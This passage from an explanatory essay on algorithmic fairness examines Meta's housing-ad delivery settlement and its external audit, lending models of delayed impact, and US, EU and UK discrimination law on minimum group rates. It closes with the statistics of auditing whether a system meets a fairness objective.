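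½ × (|women's actual share − women's eligible share| + |men's actual share − men's eligible share|)

which here is 10 percentage points. The settlement calls this quantity "variance", and it is roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to the other to make the shares match. At 600 and 400 views the difference would be zero, and the ad would account for 0.1% of each group's views. The rule is therefore an equal-rate constraint with a tolerance, except that the rates count views rather than people.

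Meta has to keep only a share of its housing ads within the tolerance. In January 2023 it agreed with the government on coverage targets that set this share for each four-month period.

| Largest difference allowed | Ads with 300 or more views | Ads with 1,000 or more views |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: 10 points | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender: 5 points | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race: 10 points | 80.1% | 81.0% |
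| Estimated race: 5 points | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Users tell Meta their gender, and Meta estimates their race from surnames and postal codes.

To meet the targets, Meta changes the bids in its ad auctions. Each time a user is about to see an ad, the competing ads are ranked by

bid × estimated chance that the user will act on the ad + quality score

If a housing ad has reached too few women, the system can raise the bid for viewers who are likely to correct the imbalance or lower it for others. It bases this adjustment on the latest measured difference and a numerical summary of the viewer, and does not receive the viewer's gender or race.

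### What the settlement left out

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, an audit by Basileal Imana and three colleagues, points out that an ad can satisfy these terms without reaching more people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a difference of zero.

The targets also count every ad above the threshold equally, whether it has a thousand views or a million. To estimate how much this could matter, the auditors analyzed about 33,000 political ads from Meta's public library, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 79% of the views. The settlement lets 19% of housing ads exceed the 10-point limit for race, so Meta could in principle meet that target while leaving most views outside it. With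 the 5-point limit, the exempt ads could account for 90% of the views. The auditors don't claim that Meta chose to exempt the largest ads.

Meta wasn't required to maintain the total number of views, which makes levelling down possible. Of the omissions, this is the most relevant to the choice between minimum and equal rates. Requiring a minimum number of people reached in each group would address both this and the repeated views, because showing an ad less often or showing it to the same woman 100 times wouldn't help Meta meet the minimum. Meta could still exempt the largest ads if the minimum also applied to only a share of ads.

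### What happened to reach and cost

The auditors bought pairs of identical ads and switched Meta's system on for one ad in each pair by labelling it as housing. The ads were for a hair product, golf, insurance, a financial product and two education providers. The auditors couldn't use real housing ads, because advertisers must label those as housing, which switches the system on for both ads in a pair. For each audience, they drew 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad had a one-day budget of $20 and received about 1,500 views on average. The auditors tested each of the six ads for differences by race and by gender, with three separate audiences, which made 36 pairs.

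The system narrowed the differences. Turning it on reduced the racial difference from above 10 points in all 18 pairs that tested race to below 10 points in all of them and below 5 in 15. There was less gender difference to correct, since it was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 pairs with the system off.

The auditors couldn't see the eligible shares Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with the system on. This weakens the measurements, because the estimate partly assumes that the system works. A separate check supports the estimate, though. Meta could match only some of the people on the auditors' uploaded lists to accounts, and the matched audience was about 43% Black and 45% male. The ads with the system on had audiences that were 42% Black and 45% male.

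With the system on, the differences narrowed, but ads reached an average of 9.8% fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The auditors think this happens because the system makes views scarcer and therefore more expensive, and Meta passes this cost on to advertisers. Guidehouse, the outside firm that checks Meta's compliance, had issued five reports by the end of 2024, but it receives no information on costs.

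The auditors looked more closely at the hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women if left alone, to see which groups were losing reach. The system reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of six comparisons, including all three between men and women and one of the three by race. In a fifth, one group lost heavily without a matching gain for the other. Interest in a hair product differs between groups, so lower reach among men may matter less here than it would for a rental flat.

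Four cases out of six aren't enough to show how often levelling down happens among real housing ads, especially as all of them were for one ad chosen because it was likely to be skewed. The averages for reach and cost are more reliable because they use all 36 pairs, but they also come from small one-day campaigns. The system took a few hours to begin working, so results could differ in a campaign lasting several weeks. The two ads in each pair went to different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. If the housing label changes anything else about how Meta delivers an ad, the audit's estimate of the system's effect would include that change too.

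Meta has also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. When the auditors labelled the hair ad as housing, about 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, much closer to the 60% to 65% they saw with the system off. The evidence covers one ad, but it suggests that the numerical targets had more effect than the software.

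### Splitting the budget

Advertisers can narrow a gap between groups without reaching fewer people. In another 36 comparisons, the auditors ran one $20 campaign with Meta's system on, alongside four $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the four small campaigns together reached more people in each group the auditors examined (Black users, white users, women and men), so each person cost less to reach. The audit doesn't report the average gain.

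This result counts against Meta's method but not against equality as a goal, because equal budgets also aim for a balanced audience. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of views, because some groups cost more to reach. Splitting budgets also becomes harder as the number of overlapping groups grows. Landlords couldn't split budgets this way themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on protected characteristics. The auditors suggest that Meta could do it for advertisers, using the race estimates it already makes.

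When $20 is divided among four groups, spending $5 on each makes spending equal and also gives the highest possible minimum per group. A minimum of $4 would leave $4 to spend wherever views were cheapest. That might reach more people in total, but the audit didn't include this option.

The auditors' other proposal is to require that the system never reduce an ad's total number of views. That would prevent levelling down by cutting total views, but it wouldn't protect each group. Suppose that an ad gets 600 views from Black users and 400 from white users with the system off. If the system changes this to 430 and 570, the total stays at 1,000 but Black users lose 170 views. To prevent that, Meta would need a floor for each group, such as the number of views it gets with the system off.

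In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that its oversight of the settlement would end on June 27, 2026. The docket copy in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, lists no filings after January 2023. Unless the parties later agreed to an extension, Meta has had no court-supervised duty to meet the coverage targets since June 27, 2026.

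### When a loan changes the borrower's prospects

The tests so far measure only the immediate results of a decision, but a decision can also change how likely someone is to succeed next time. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model of bank loans in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Suppose that repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. A borrower whose chance of repaying is p can then expect a change of

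75p − 150(1 − p)

points. This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. As the bank lends to more and more of a group, the group's average score therefore rises at first and later falls.

Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise, lower or not change the disadvantaged group's average score. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximizes profit never lowers it. For example, a bank that earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default breaks even when an applicant's chance of repaying is five-sixths, or about 83%. Everyone it accepts can expect their score to rise, but it also rejects people with chances between 67% and 83%, who would gain from a loan on average. A fairness rule helps the group if it leads the bank to accept these people, and harms the group if it leads the bank to accept people far enough below 67%.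 The rule is less likely to cause this harm if the bank underestimates how many people in the group would repay.

Under this model, the effect on a group depends only on which of its own members get loans. If a minimum rate and an equal-rate constraint both bring group B's loan rate to 40%, its average score changes by the same amount. The minimum avoids cutting group A's rate, but if 40% is too high for B, it harms B as much as the equal-rate constraint does. Liu and colleagues suggest the more direct objective of raising the group's average score as far as possible within a limit on the bank's lost profit.

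### When a fairer policy is better for the lender

Valdrighi and colleagues compared maximin with an objective that closes the gap between groups. In their model, a lender applies each group's cut-off twice to the same people, whose scores change between rounds. They showed when the tradeoff that lenders usually expect between profit and fairness can disappear after the first round of loans.

Suppose an applicant in the worse-off group has an 80% chance of repaying, just below the break-even point. The bank gains 1 unit if a loan is repaid and loses 5 if it isn't, so lending to this applicant loses 0.2 units on average. If the applicant repays, suppose their chance of repaying next time is 90%, so a second loan earns an average of 0.4 units. If they default, the bank turns them away and earns nothing in the second round. The expected second-round profit is therefore 80% of 0.4, or 0.32 units.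 If the bank had rejected the applicant the first time and their score hadn't changed, it would reject them again and earn nothing.

The theorem for maximin generalizes this case. It applies when lending to people in the worse-off group at the break-even point leaves them, on average, in a better state for the lender than rejecting them would. For a lender that counts only the results of the loans it makes, this condition holds whenever repayment improves a borrower's later chances. Under this condition, there is a minimum weight on fairness such that for any lower weight, including zero, some higher weight does at least as well in the second round for both the lender and the worst-off group, and strictly better for one of them.

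The worst-off group's position is safe because of how scores change in the model. People who repay stay above the cut-off, and rejected people stay below it because rejection never raises a score. Only borrowers who default can fall below the cut-off, and a stricter policy would already have rejected those who scored just below its own cut-off.

The theorem has two more conditions for the objective that closes the gap. The lender's gain on the worse-off group must outweigh its loss from rejecting good applicants in the other group. The worse-off group must also not overtake the other after the scores change, since the gap could then widen in the opposite direction.

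One simulation used Federal Reserve credit data on white and Black consumers, who made up 88% and 12% of the sample. Repayment raised an applicant's credit score by 75 points, default lowered it by 150 and rejection lowered it by 50. Under maximin, a moderate weight on fairness improved the lender's second-round result. Under the gap objective, the lender did best with no weight on fairness, because it lost more by turning away white applicants than it gained by accepting more Black applicants.

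The researchers then varied the reward for repayment under maximin. With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655.

| Points added by repayment | Weight below which a higher weight was better | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants was the same in all three cases. The more a repaid loan improved a borrower's prospects, the further the lender could lower the cut-off for Black applicants before fairness and profit conflicted again.

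The comparison covers only the second round, so it leaves out the lender's first-round loss. If repayment had raised the applicant's chance from 80% to only 85%, the expected second-round profit would be 0.08 units. That still beats the stricter policy's result of zero, but it doesn't make up for the 0.2 units lost in the first round. If the lender lowers the cut-off very slightly, the second-round gain does cover the first-round loss, because lending to people at the break-even point costs almost nothing. Larger reductions may need several rounds to recover their losses, and the model has only one round of changes.

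A lender can also gain while borrowers become worse off. In another simulation, scores fell by 150 points after a default and could never rise. The lender measured its loss by accuracy, so rejecting someone who would have repaid counted as an error. More weight on fairness led it to accept people who were more likely to default than repay. When they defaulted, their scores fell, and rejecting them next time became the correct decision. The lender's accuracy improved, but Black applicants became less likely to repay. When the lender counted profits and losses on loans instead, it gained nothing from this.

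### What carries over to a fixed floor

Valdrighi and colleagues didn't test a fixed floor, but part of its effect follows from their model. A floor between the two groups' current rates has the same effect as maximin, as it did for the city, because under either objective the lender lowers only the worse-off group's cut-off. They also proved that the lender's first-round loss grows faster and faster as a group's rate moves away from the preferred level, so every such floor leads to the same first-round policy as maximin with some weight.

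The main result therefore also applies to floors. If repayment improves later prospects, a floor slightly above the worse-off group's current rate leaves a profit-seeking lender better off in the second round than no floor. In the simulation where repayment added 75 points, any floor that left the cut-off above about 580 should have been worse than some higher floor.

The equivalence ends after the first round, because a floor fixes the rate rather than the cut-off. Suppose a lender meets a 40% floor by accepting 400 of 1,000 people, and 60 of them default and fall below the cut-off. At the same cut-off, only 34% now qualify. Since rejected people's scores never rise in this model, the lender can only get back to 40% by lowering the cut-off again and accepting people who are less likely to repay. If it does this repeatedly, it may lend to people whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds,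 and their scores would then fall on average. A shortfall penalty with a moderate weight would let the lender stop before that point.

A floor on the true positive rate has a different weakness, because harm to a group can raise its rate. Suppose that 400 people in a group would repay a loan and the lender accepts 240 of them, a rate of 60%. If rejection damages people's finances so badly that 100 of the other 160 could no longer repay, the rate rises to 240 of 300, or 80%, with no extra loans. Valdrighi and colleagues found that a measure that counts only wrongful rejections can improve through this kind of harm. The selection rate can't rise this way, because it is a share of the whole group, including people who can no longer repay.

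All of this assumes that the lender can make more loans to one group without making fewer to the other. If its funds are limited, setting a minimum rate for the worse-off group also raises the other group's cut-off. The lender then gains overall only if its gain on one group exceeds its loss on the other, as is also true when it closes the gap between the groups' rates.

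## What discrimination law requires

Until now the city, the bank and the hospital could choose any cut-offs they liked. Discrimination law limits both the results an institution may produce and the methods it may use to change them. Courts applying it mostly compare groups, so a city that has met its own 40% floor can still lose a case about the gap that remains. (Disability law is a partial exception, because an employer may owe a disabled person reasonable adjustments whatever happens to anyone else.)

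Suppose A and B are racial groups and the training course is the route into city jobs. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law on job discrimination, would then apply.

### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the best-known American test for a gap between groups' selection rates, as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The test's wording appears in both the 2010 and 2024 editions of the Code of Federal Regulations.

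| Policy (A/B) | B's rate ÷ A's rate | Passes four-fifths? | Meets a 40% floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30 | 0.50 | No | No |
| 60/40 | 0.67 | No | Yes |
| 60/48 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 37.5/30 | 0.80 | Yes | No, both groups fall short |

With acceptance rates of 60% for A and 40% for B, the city has kept its promise to B but still fails the test. With rates of 37.5% and 30% it passes, although it has taken 225 places from A and given none to B. Any floor set at 80% of the top group's current rate, rather than fixed in advance, has this weakness, because an institution can comply by accepting fewer people from A and no more from B.

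The four-fifths guideline is a screening test and doesn't settle what is lawful. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. According to JD Supra, the EEOC has called the guideline a "rule of thumb". In *Title VII and AI* (2023), it explained how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools, but it removed that document from its website in January 2025.

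The 1978 text also allows exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still show adverse impact if the difference is large enough to matter in practice and unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between selection rates of 60% and 48% is more than five standard deviations from zero, and the Supreme Court has treated differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. A ratio below 0.8 may mean little when the numbers are small. If an employer hires three of five applicants from one group and two of five from another, the ratio is 0.67, but a difference of one hire could easily be due to chance.

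The rates are based on applicants, so at 60/30 the ratio is 1 if only 800 people in A and 400 in B apply. The agencies anticipated this problem too. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count against an employer that has discouraged one group from applying.

### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

Title VII prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group more than others, without an adequate reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to doing the job. Congress added disparate impact to the text of Title VII in 1991.

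A disparate-impact case has three steps, which Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe for automated systems:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, usually with statistics.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant can still win by proving that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

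Meeting a minimum group rate doesn't resolve any of these questions. If the rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, a claimant from B can complete the first step of a disparate impact claim, and the city must then show that its scores predict who will finish.

Equal or better overall results for a group may not protect an employer if an earlier step in selection put that group at a disadvantage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had promoted 23% of Black candidates and 14% of white candidates. But it had first excluded everyone who failed a written test, which 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The Supreme Court held that the final promotion rates were no defence against a claim by the Black candidates who had failed the test. A city that scores applicants, interviews them and then corrects the group rates at the end could face the same claim about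 the scores.

### Why separate cut-offs may be unlawful

To reach 60/40 at the lowest loss, the city admits people in B who have a 40% chance of finishing and rejects people in A with the same chance. A rejected applicant from A can point out that only race made the difference, which is disparate treatment. In 1991 Congress also barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex or the other protected characteristics. The ban has no exception for good purposes. It was aimed at conventional tests, and a city could argue that a computer's prediction isn't one, but building a system on that argument would be risky.

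The same objection applies to 45/45, which also needs separate cut-offs, and it applies whether the formula contains a constraint or a penalty. A city is also a public body, so the Constitution requires an exceptionally strong justification for any use of race.

A single cut-off avoids the problem of treatment but may do nothing about impact. With the city's four score bands, these are the choices:

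| Bands admitted in both groups | Policy (A/B) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top band | 30/15 | 0.5 |
| Top two | 60/30 | 0.5 |
| Top three | 80/40 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 100/100 | 1 |

Admitting the top three bands meets the 40% floor without treating anyone differently by race. But B's rate is still half of A's, so a disparate-impact claim would be as easy to start as it was when the rates were 60% and 30%.

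Hiding the group from the system does not reliably avoid legal problems either, since a model may still apply different cut-offs in effect, as Wilms and Heitz found. Cen and colleagues report that lawyers usually apply disparate impact to automated systems, because it is hard to ascribe intent to a model, but that some would apply disparate treatment when the protected attribute is an input. If a developer deliberately trains a model to move group rates, a court could examine the developer's intent instead.

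*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits how an employer may respond to a bad ratio between groups' pass rates. On a promotion exam for fire captains in New Haven, Connecticut, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. To justify it, New Haven would have needed a strong basis in evidence to believe it would lose such a suit. Failing the four-fifths test wasn't enough, because that bears only on the first of the three steps. The case concerned results that people had already earned, but an employer has more freedom to choose a fairer test before anyone takes it.

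### Less discriminatory alternatives

An employer with a good business reason for its practice can still lose if it refused an alternative that would have served the purpose with less disparate impact. Under Title VII, the claimant must prove that such an alternative exists. Under the 1978 guidelines, however, employers checking a test's validity should look for alternatives themselves, including other ways of using the same test.

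Cen and colleagues treat this as a search for the Pareto frontier of performance and fairness. If the employer's model is on the frontier, no alternative performs as well and is fairer. The city's 60/30 policy is on the frontier. Moving to 60/40 would narrow the gap by ten points and lose just under 4% of the total value. The 60/40 policy might still count as an alternative under the standard Cen and colleagues describe, which is comparable performance without undue hardship, but a standard of equal effectiveness would rule it out.

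60/40 is also a difficult alternative because it uses separate cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz connect their work to this legal test, but their frontier includes rules that treat the groups differently, so an employer that falls short of the frontier may have no lawful way to reach it. More promising alternatives change what goes into the score. The city might drop a question that predicts little and counts against many people in B, or collect information that identifies more of B's likely finishers.

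The test also compares the groups' rates with each other, so an alternative does not have to raise B's rate. A policy that only lowers A's rate would count as less discriminatory if it served the city equally well.

Proving any of this is expensive, because a claimant may need to train a model as good as the employer's without the employer's computing power, data or access. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating the frontier to the size of the contested model. The employer would still have to disclose a small sample of its training data and estimates of the sizes of its model and full training set. Cen and colleagues measured fairness by the gap in selection rates and tested the method on synthetic data, so how well it works on a real hiring system is unknown.

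### American law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact, although Congress hasn't repealed it. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281; JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

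The Supreme Court then narrowed a related law. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it held that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act creates liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's legal advisers applied similar reasoning to employment in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). They concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race, and they read each of the three steps in the employer's favour:

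- The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and the like are presumptively job-related.
- The claimant must prove that an alternative is equally effective, costs included. If that is reasonably debatable, the claimant loses.

The opinion also bears on levelling down, because the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral measure to be intentional discrimination against people who are "balanced down" if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that reading, a city that cut A's rate to 37.5% to pass the four-fifths test would be discriminating against A. The courts have not clearly gone that far. The opinion relies partly on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's decision not to hear a challenge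 to a race-neutral school admissions policy, which an appeals court had upheld.

Other agencies quickly withdrew rules and guidance or gave up cases. The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective July 6, 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. An employer that enforces a floor by preferring one group has therefore lost a possible defence. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules that month, and in August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate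 Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

The EEOC is moving to rescind the four-fifths guideline. Its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's summary says that rescission would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. In June, the White House's regulatory office renewed the associated recordkeeping requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026), so employers may continue to record selection rates by group after the EEOC stops applying the four-fifths test.

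None of this changes Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) notes that private claimants can still sue. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers. Their concern is reasonable, because an employer that stops checking its rates is relying on the current government's enforcement policy, which doesn't bind private claimants. Applicants from A can sue too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't face a higher burden in disparate-treatment cases.

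Claims under state law also survive (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). California's employment law covers disparate impact, and its rules for automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish each group's selection rate as a ratio of the highest group's, but the law sets no minimum ratio. A state or city cannot authorise separate cut-offs that Title VII forbids.

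### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Section 19 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 is similar and allows such a practice only if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Neither law contains a four-fifths test or any other fixed ratio.

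In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), minority candidates passed a civil service exam at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference, only show that the exam put the group, and them as members of it, at a disadvantage. The employer could then try to justify the exam.

The biggest practical difference from the United States is the burden of justification. The institution has to defend its method as necessary, which is hard if a less discriminatory one would have worked about as well. A city with a 60/40 policy could cite its floor as evidence that it had tried to limit the disadvantage to B, but it would still have to justify the 20-point gap between the groups.

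### The limits of positive action

In Europe, separate cut-offs by race or sex are direct discrimination, which institutions generally can't justify with a good aim. The cut-offs need to fit within the rules on positive action, meaning measures to help a disadvantaged or under-represented group.

The EU's Court of Justice has set the limits mostly in cases about preferences for women in public jobs. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference that did not apply if something specific to the man tilted the balance in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could prefer a less qualified woman. Using a lower cut-off for one group to enforce a minimum group rate looks most like the Swedish rule.

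But the Court has allowed more preference in training. In *Badeck* (2000) it accepted a rule in the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half the training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented. If too few women applied despite efforts to reach them, men could take the places. The Court stressed that the state had no monopoly on this training, so men could train elsewhere. Such a reservation is close to a minimum rate. If the city had 900 places and reserved half for B, B's rate would be 45%. The ruling supports the city less if its course is the only way into the job.

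The UK also distinguishes training from hiring. Section 158 of the Equality Act lets an institution take proportionate steps if it reasonably thinks that a group is disadvantaged, has different needs or participates at a disproportionately low rate. Evening classes and advertising aimed at B would be fairly safe. For hiring and promotion, section 159 allows a preference only between equally qualified candidates, and not as a general policy. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates who had passed its interviews as equal, then preferred some from under-represented groups. In *Furlong* (2019) an employment tribunal found this unlawful because the force had evidence that some were better than others. Passing a cut-off doesn't make two people equally qualified, so an employer can't lower the cut-off until enough people in B pass and then treat everyone above it as tied.

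Government guidance from 2023 also warns British employers against quotas. A minimum rate that triggers outreach when group B falls below it is easier to defend than one that forces the system to select someone.

### Levelling down as a remedy

When a court finds unequal treatment, someone has to decide whether to improve the disadvantaged group's position or worsen the other group's. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the second option, called levelling down, fails the substantive aims of equality law, which include improving the position of disadvantaged groups. European courts have often given those groups a remedy for past unequal treatment while letting institutions level down in the future.

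Equal pay law favours raising the lower wage over cutting the higher one. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), the Court of Justice dismissed the objection that an employer could comply without raising the lower wage. The UK's Equality Act improves the worse-off employee's contract to match the better one, and the American Equal Pay Act forbids employers to cut anyone's wages to comply.

The law can allow an employer to equalize pensions by making the better-treated group worse off. In *Smith v Avdel Systems* (1994), a British company had let women draw a full pension at 60 and men at 65, then raised the women's age to 65. The European Court of Justice held that men were entitled to the women's terms for service between the Court's earlier ruling on pension equality and the company's change. For later service, the company could apply the pension age of 65 to everyone.

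Something similar happened in Austria, where the law made Good Friday a paid holiday only for members of four churches. In *Cresco Investigation* (2019), the Court held that employers had to offer the same benefit to everyone else until Austria changed the law. Within weeks Austria abolished the holiday for everyone and instead let employees choose one day of their existing leave that the employer normally couldn't refuse.

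In *Steinfeld and Keidan* (2018), the UK Supreme Court also left the choice between levelling up and levelling down to politicians. Only same-sex couples could form civil partnerships at the time, and the government was considering whether to extend them or abolish them. The court declared the inequality incompatible with human rights law, and Parliament extended civil partnerships to everyone. American courts have sometimes made the choice themselves and levelled down. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), unmarried mothers could pass on citizenship on easier terms than unmarried fathers, and the US Supreme Court applied the stricter terms to both until Congress decided otherwise.

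The protections against pay cuts don't cover places on a training course. Under *Avdel* and *Cresco*, a European city that lost a case over admitting 60% of group A and 30% of group B might have to compensate people in B for past rejections, but it could probably admit 30% of each group the following year.

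## Checking whether a system meets its objective

Anyone who has to enforce a promise about group rates, whether a court, a regulator or the city itself, needs to know what the rates are. If the question is how the city treated last year's 2,000 people, it can count the offers and get an exact answer. Sampling error matters when an outside auditor sees only some of the records, when the city knows the true outcome for only some people, or when the question is how the system will treat future applicants. The check then has five steps:

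1. Fix the rate and its denominator, which is the set of people among whom the city calculates it.
2. Fix the groups.
3. Estimate each group's rate, with a range that reflects the sample size.
4. Report the rates together with the gaps.
5. Repeat the check after deployment.

The city should finish the first two steps before anyone sees the results, because changing the denominator or the groups afterward can change whether the same system meets the objective.

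### Choosing the denominator and the groups

The city knows results only for people who had places, so a true positive rate calculated from those results is 100% in both groups. To get a real estimate at 60/30, the city could give places to 50 of the 700 rejected people in B, chosen at random. If 11 of the 50 finish, about 154 of the 700 would have finished, which puts B's rate at 240 of 394, or 61%. Because the sample is so small, anything from about 51% to 77% is plausible.

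The city also has to decide whether someone who applies twice counts once or twice. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, includes a comparison of true positive rates for two racial groups. One group's rate was based on 43 hospital readmissions from only 38 patients, and the other's on 31 readmissions from only 24 patients. Meta's compliance measure has a similar flaw because it counts views rather than people.

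Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much such choices can affect the result. They trained models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, using 61,440 combinations of design choices, and evaluated each model in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared white people with everyone else or every racial group separately, whether they kept or dropped small groups, and whether they used all the test data or only part of it, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens. Their measure was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 94.5% of the models, changing only the evaluation moved the result by at least 0.9.

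Some of that movement is probably due to chance. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a group of one or two people can easily have a rate of 0% or 100%. But a developer could publish only the most favorable of the 28 results. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a related trick, in which a developer calculates many fairness measures and reports only those the system passes. Publishing the choices in advance, or all the results afterwards, makes both tricks harder.

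If the auditor has to guess people's groups, the guesses add another error. Suppose that 20% of the people labelled A belong to B and 20% of those labelled B belong to A, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the city's decisions. If the true rates are 60% for A and 30% for B, the auditor would measure 54% and 36%. The gap would appear to be 18 points instead of 30, and B's shortfall 4 points instead of 10. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) offers ways to estimate this kind of error, but warns that guesses may be much less accurate for the smallest groups.

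### How many people a check needs

Suppose an auditor samples people in B and finds that 44% of them got offers. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate p in a sample of n people is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If group B's observed rate is 44%, the 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 54% with a sample of 100 people and about 41% to 47% with 1,000. Only the larger sample is enough to show that B's rate is above the 40% minimum. The auditor needs about 600 people before the whole interval lies above 40%.

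Whether the system passes on the smaller sample depends on what the auditor presumes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, distinguishes two presumptions. An auditor who presumes compliance passes the system unless the data show a violation, while one who presumes non-compliance fails it until the data show that it complies. The sample of 100 shows neither, so the system passes under the first presumption and fails under the second.

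Presuming compliance rewards the city for collecting little data. With 100 people, even an observed rate of 36% would pass, because the interval runs from 27% to 45%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "certificate of fairness" that has this weakness. A system receives the certificate when the interval for each group's difference from a target, usually the population average, includes zero. If the average selection rate is 50% and the city selects 7 of 20 people in a group, the group's rate is 15 points below average, but the sample is too small to rule out a difference of zero.

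*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends a third verdict, "Insufficient Information", for intervals too wide to settle the question. It also puts the burden of proof on the firm, because the firm controls the system. Putting the burden on the city makes sense for the city's floor too, since the city holds the records and can collect more.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem for equal rates. With a million people in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant, though few people would think it mattered. An equal-rate check therefore needs a stated tolerance.

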